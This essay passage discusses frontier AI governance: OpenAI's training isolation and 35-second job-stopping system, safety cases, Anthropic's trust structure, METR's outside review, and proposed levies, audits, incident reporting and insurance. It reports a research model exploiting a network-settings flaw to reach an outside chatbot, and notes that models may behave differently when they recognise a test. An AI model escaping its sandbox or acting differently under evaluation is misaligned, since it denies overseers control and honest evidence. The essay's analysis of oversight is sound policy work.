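OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face breach by publishing *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, which sets out the most detailed controls any AI company has described. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's good behaviour to prevent harm.

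OpenAI has also built a central system, described in *Control Room*, that tracks every research job that runs a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system fails. This is good design for a period without disasters, because if people neglect the system and it fails, the work stops instead of continuing unprotected.

OpenAI's 35-second limit for stopping a job starts only when somebody decides to stop it. On 20 September a research model found a flaw in its network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Jobs now stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.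 For problems the monitors don't detect, the delay will still depend on how alert people are and how willing they are to interrupt expensive work.

OpenAI's safety cases are less developed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Nuclear and aviation companies have used them for decades. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documents should be compulsory before certain kinds of frontier training runs continue. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the company was still writing the framework for them.

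The company's management also makes the final decision on safeguards. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Nobody outside the company takes part. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California and the EU, OpenAI also says it will update the document as its processes change. A company can weaken its rules, but California requires it to publish and explain any important change to its framework within 30 days.

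Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. Time magazine reported that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that stopping would help nobody while competitors carried on. The same revision added regular public reports on risk, which are a new source of evidence.

In August, OpenAI began rewriting its framework to strengthen it after a forthcoming model came close to its highest category of cyber risk. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing power. If OpenAI published this figure every year, outsiders could use it to measure the company's attention to risk. Monitoring is also an obvious place to save money. A company that halved its monitoring would free a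 lot of computing power for research, and in a year without incidents nobody outside would notice.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect the company from financial pressure. Its trustees elect a majority of the board and may not directly own Anthropic stock. According to Fortune's account of Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares, a separate company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. That arrangement ends if fewer than three co-founders remain in the separate company for 90 days. Public shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to cut safety spending.

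The trust does much less to keep the people in charge from losing interest in safety. The trustees choose directors, but nothing requires those directors to spend a given amount on safety or to publish what they spend. The Orleans Levee Board had no outside shareholders either, but it still spent much of its time on marinas. The trust's powers have no end date, though Anthropic can amend them.

### What outsiders can find out

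The evaluation group METR showed the value of outside checking in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

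METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, something outsiders could not have learned. But METR wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk, so its agreement is less reassuring than a passed inspection in an older industry. A finding that rests on limited capabilities also stops being valid when capabilities improve, which may happen within months in AI.

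The other limit is auditors' access to AI companies. Carson (2026), who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *The people building the most powerful AI* that METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's discretion, on its timetable and within limits it set. He wants Congress to guarantee auditors continuing access. OpenAI has since gone partway towards this voluntarily, announcing in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company under protocols for settling disputes and conflicts of interest. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the terms include time to fix problems before assessors publish. That delay is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding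 that the company's management ignored a warning.

Outside checkers also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. He said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

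These accounts don't settle who is right. A company has good reasons to control information about security flaws, and employees may hesitate to speak to an evaluator after seeing colleagues lose their jobs, whatever the cause. California's law protects safety staff who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers about a catastrophic danger, but it doesn't cover warnings to a private evaluator such as METR.

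### Four designs that could be added

A levy on AI developers could give a regulator money that doesn't depend on a yearly budget. State senator Scott Wiener included one in an early version of the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. A new state division would have charged developers fees and kept them in a separate fund, but amendments removed the division before the final vote. If developers had $90 billion in combined revenue, a levy of only 0.1 per cent would raise $90 million, about as much as the British institute spends in a year.

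The strongest objection to funding a regulator through industry fees is that it comes to depend on the companies that pay it. With about five large developers, each would supply roughly a fifth of the income, and blocking one company's best product might cut the regulator's budget. Critics have long made this complaint about the FDA, which also has to renegotiate its fee system with the industry every five years. A fixed charge for each developer would help, since the regulator would not lose income by blocking a model.

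The July version of the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, came close to scheduled retesting by including independent audits and continuing assessments. AI would need retesting at much shorter intervals than the 12 years allowed for Dutch dikes. If a hazard doubles every year, it grows by 10 per cent in about 50 days. Placing ten resident evaluators at each of five companies would cost $25 million a year at $500,000 per evaluator, or two and a half times CAISI's budget. The main difficulty is that a company will prepare for whatever the test measures, and a model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

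In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University proposed making reports of serious AI incidents compulsory and reports of other incidents voluntary. The voluntary part could include a confidential channel for near misses, modelled on the one NASA runs for pilots. An office of 20 analysts at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year. This looks like the best value of the four, because it would produce evidence in years when there is no disaster to learn from.

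But confidential reporting could also weaken public pressure on companies. Much of that pressure in 2026 came from publicized incidents, and a company might use a confidential channel to keep an embarrassing one out of the news. Aviation avoids this by excluding accidents from its scheme. An AI scheme would need a similar exclusion. It would also need someone with a duty to act when reports of one kind become common, which the helicopter route near Reagan Airport lacked.

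The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued in a 2024 paper on tort law that AI developers should be required to insure against the harm their systems could do. He would also let courts award extra damages after a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, so that a company pays for a risk before the worst happens. A fair premium is almost impossible to estimate. For $10 billion of cover, it would be $10 million a year if the chance of a full claim in any year were 1 in 1,000, and $100 million if it were 1 in 100. No insurer has the records to choose between them. Insurers might respond by excluding the largest risks, and a company with such a policy could look safer than it was.

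### Fixing the wrong thing in place

With every design here, lawmakers risk locking in today's idea of the danger. California's law defines a frontier model partly by the computing power used to train it, more than 10^26 operations. Developers have since learned to train much more efficiently, so a very capable model can now fall below that line. In a statement supporting the FRONTIER Act, carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom said that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers, which his organisation promotes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for governments to make policy "openly and repeatedly" as capabilities change.

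Technical thresholds do need to be revised as AI changes. But each revision is also an opportunity to weaken a rule, and it will often come when companies are still paying attention and the public no longer is. Dade County's board revised its building code repeatedly for three decades. A law can reduce this problem by locking in the parts that don't depend on the technology, such as the regulator's income, the dates of tests and the evaluators' right of access, while letting experts change the content of the tests.

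Dutch flood law sets a fixed limit on each person's chance of dying in a flood, but AI law has no equivalent yet. A legislature could set a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe, but METR's review suggests that nobody could reliably tell whether a company had exceeded it.
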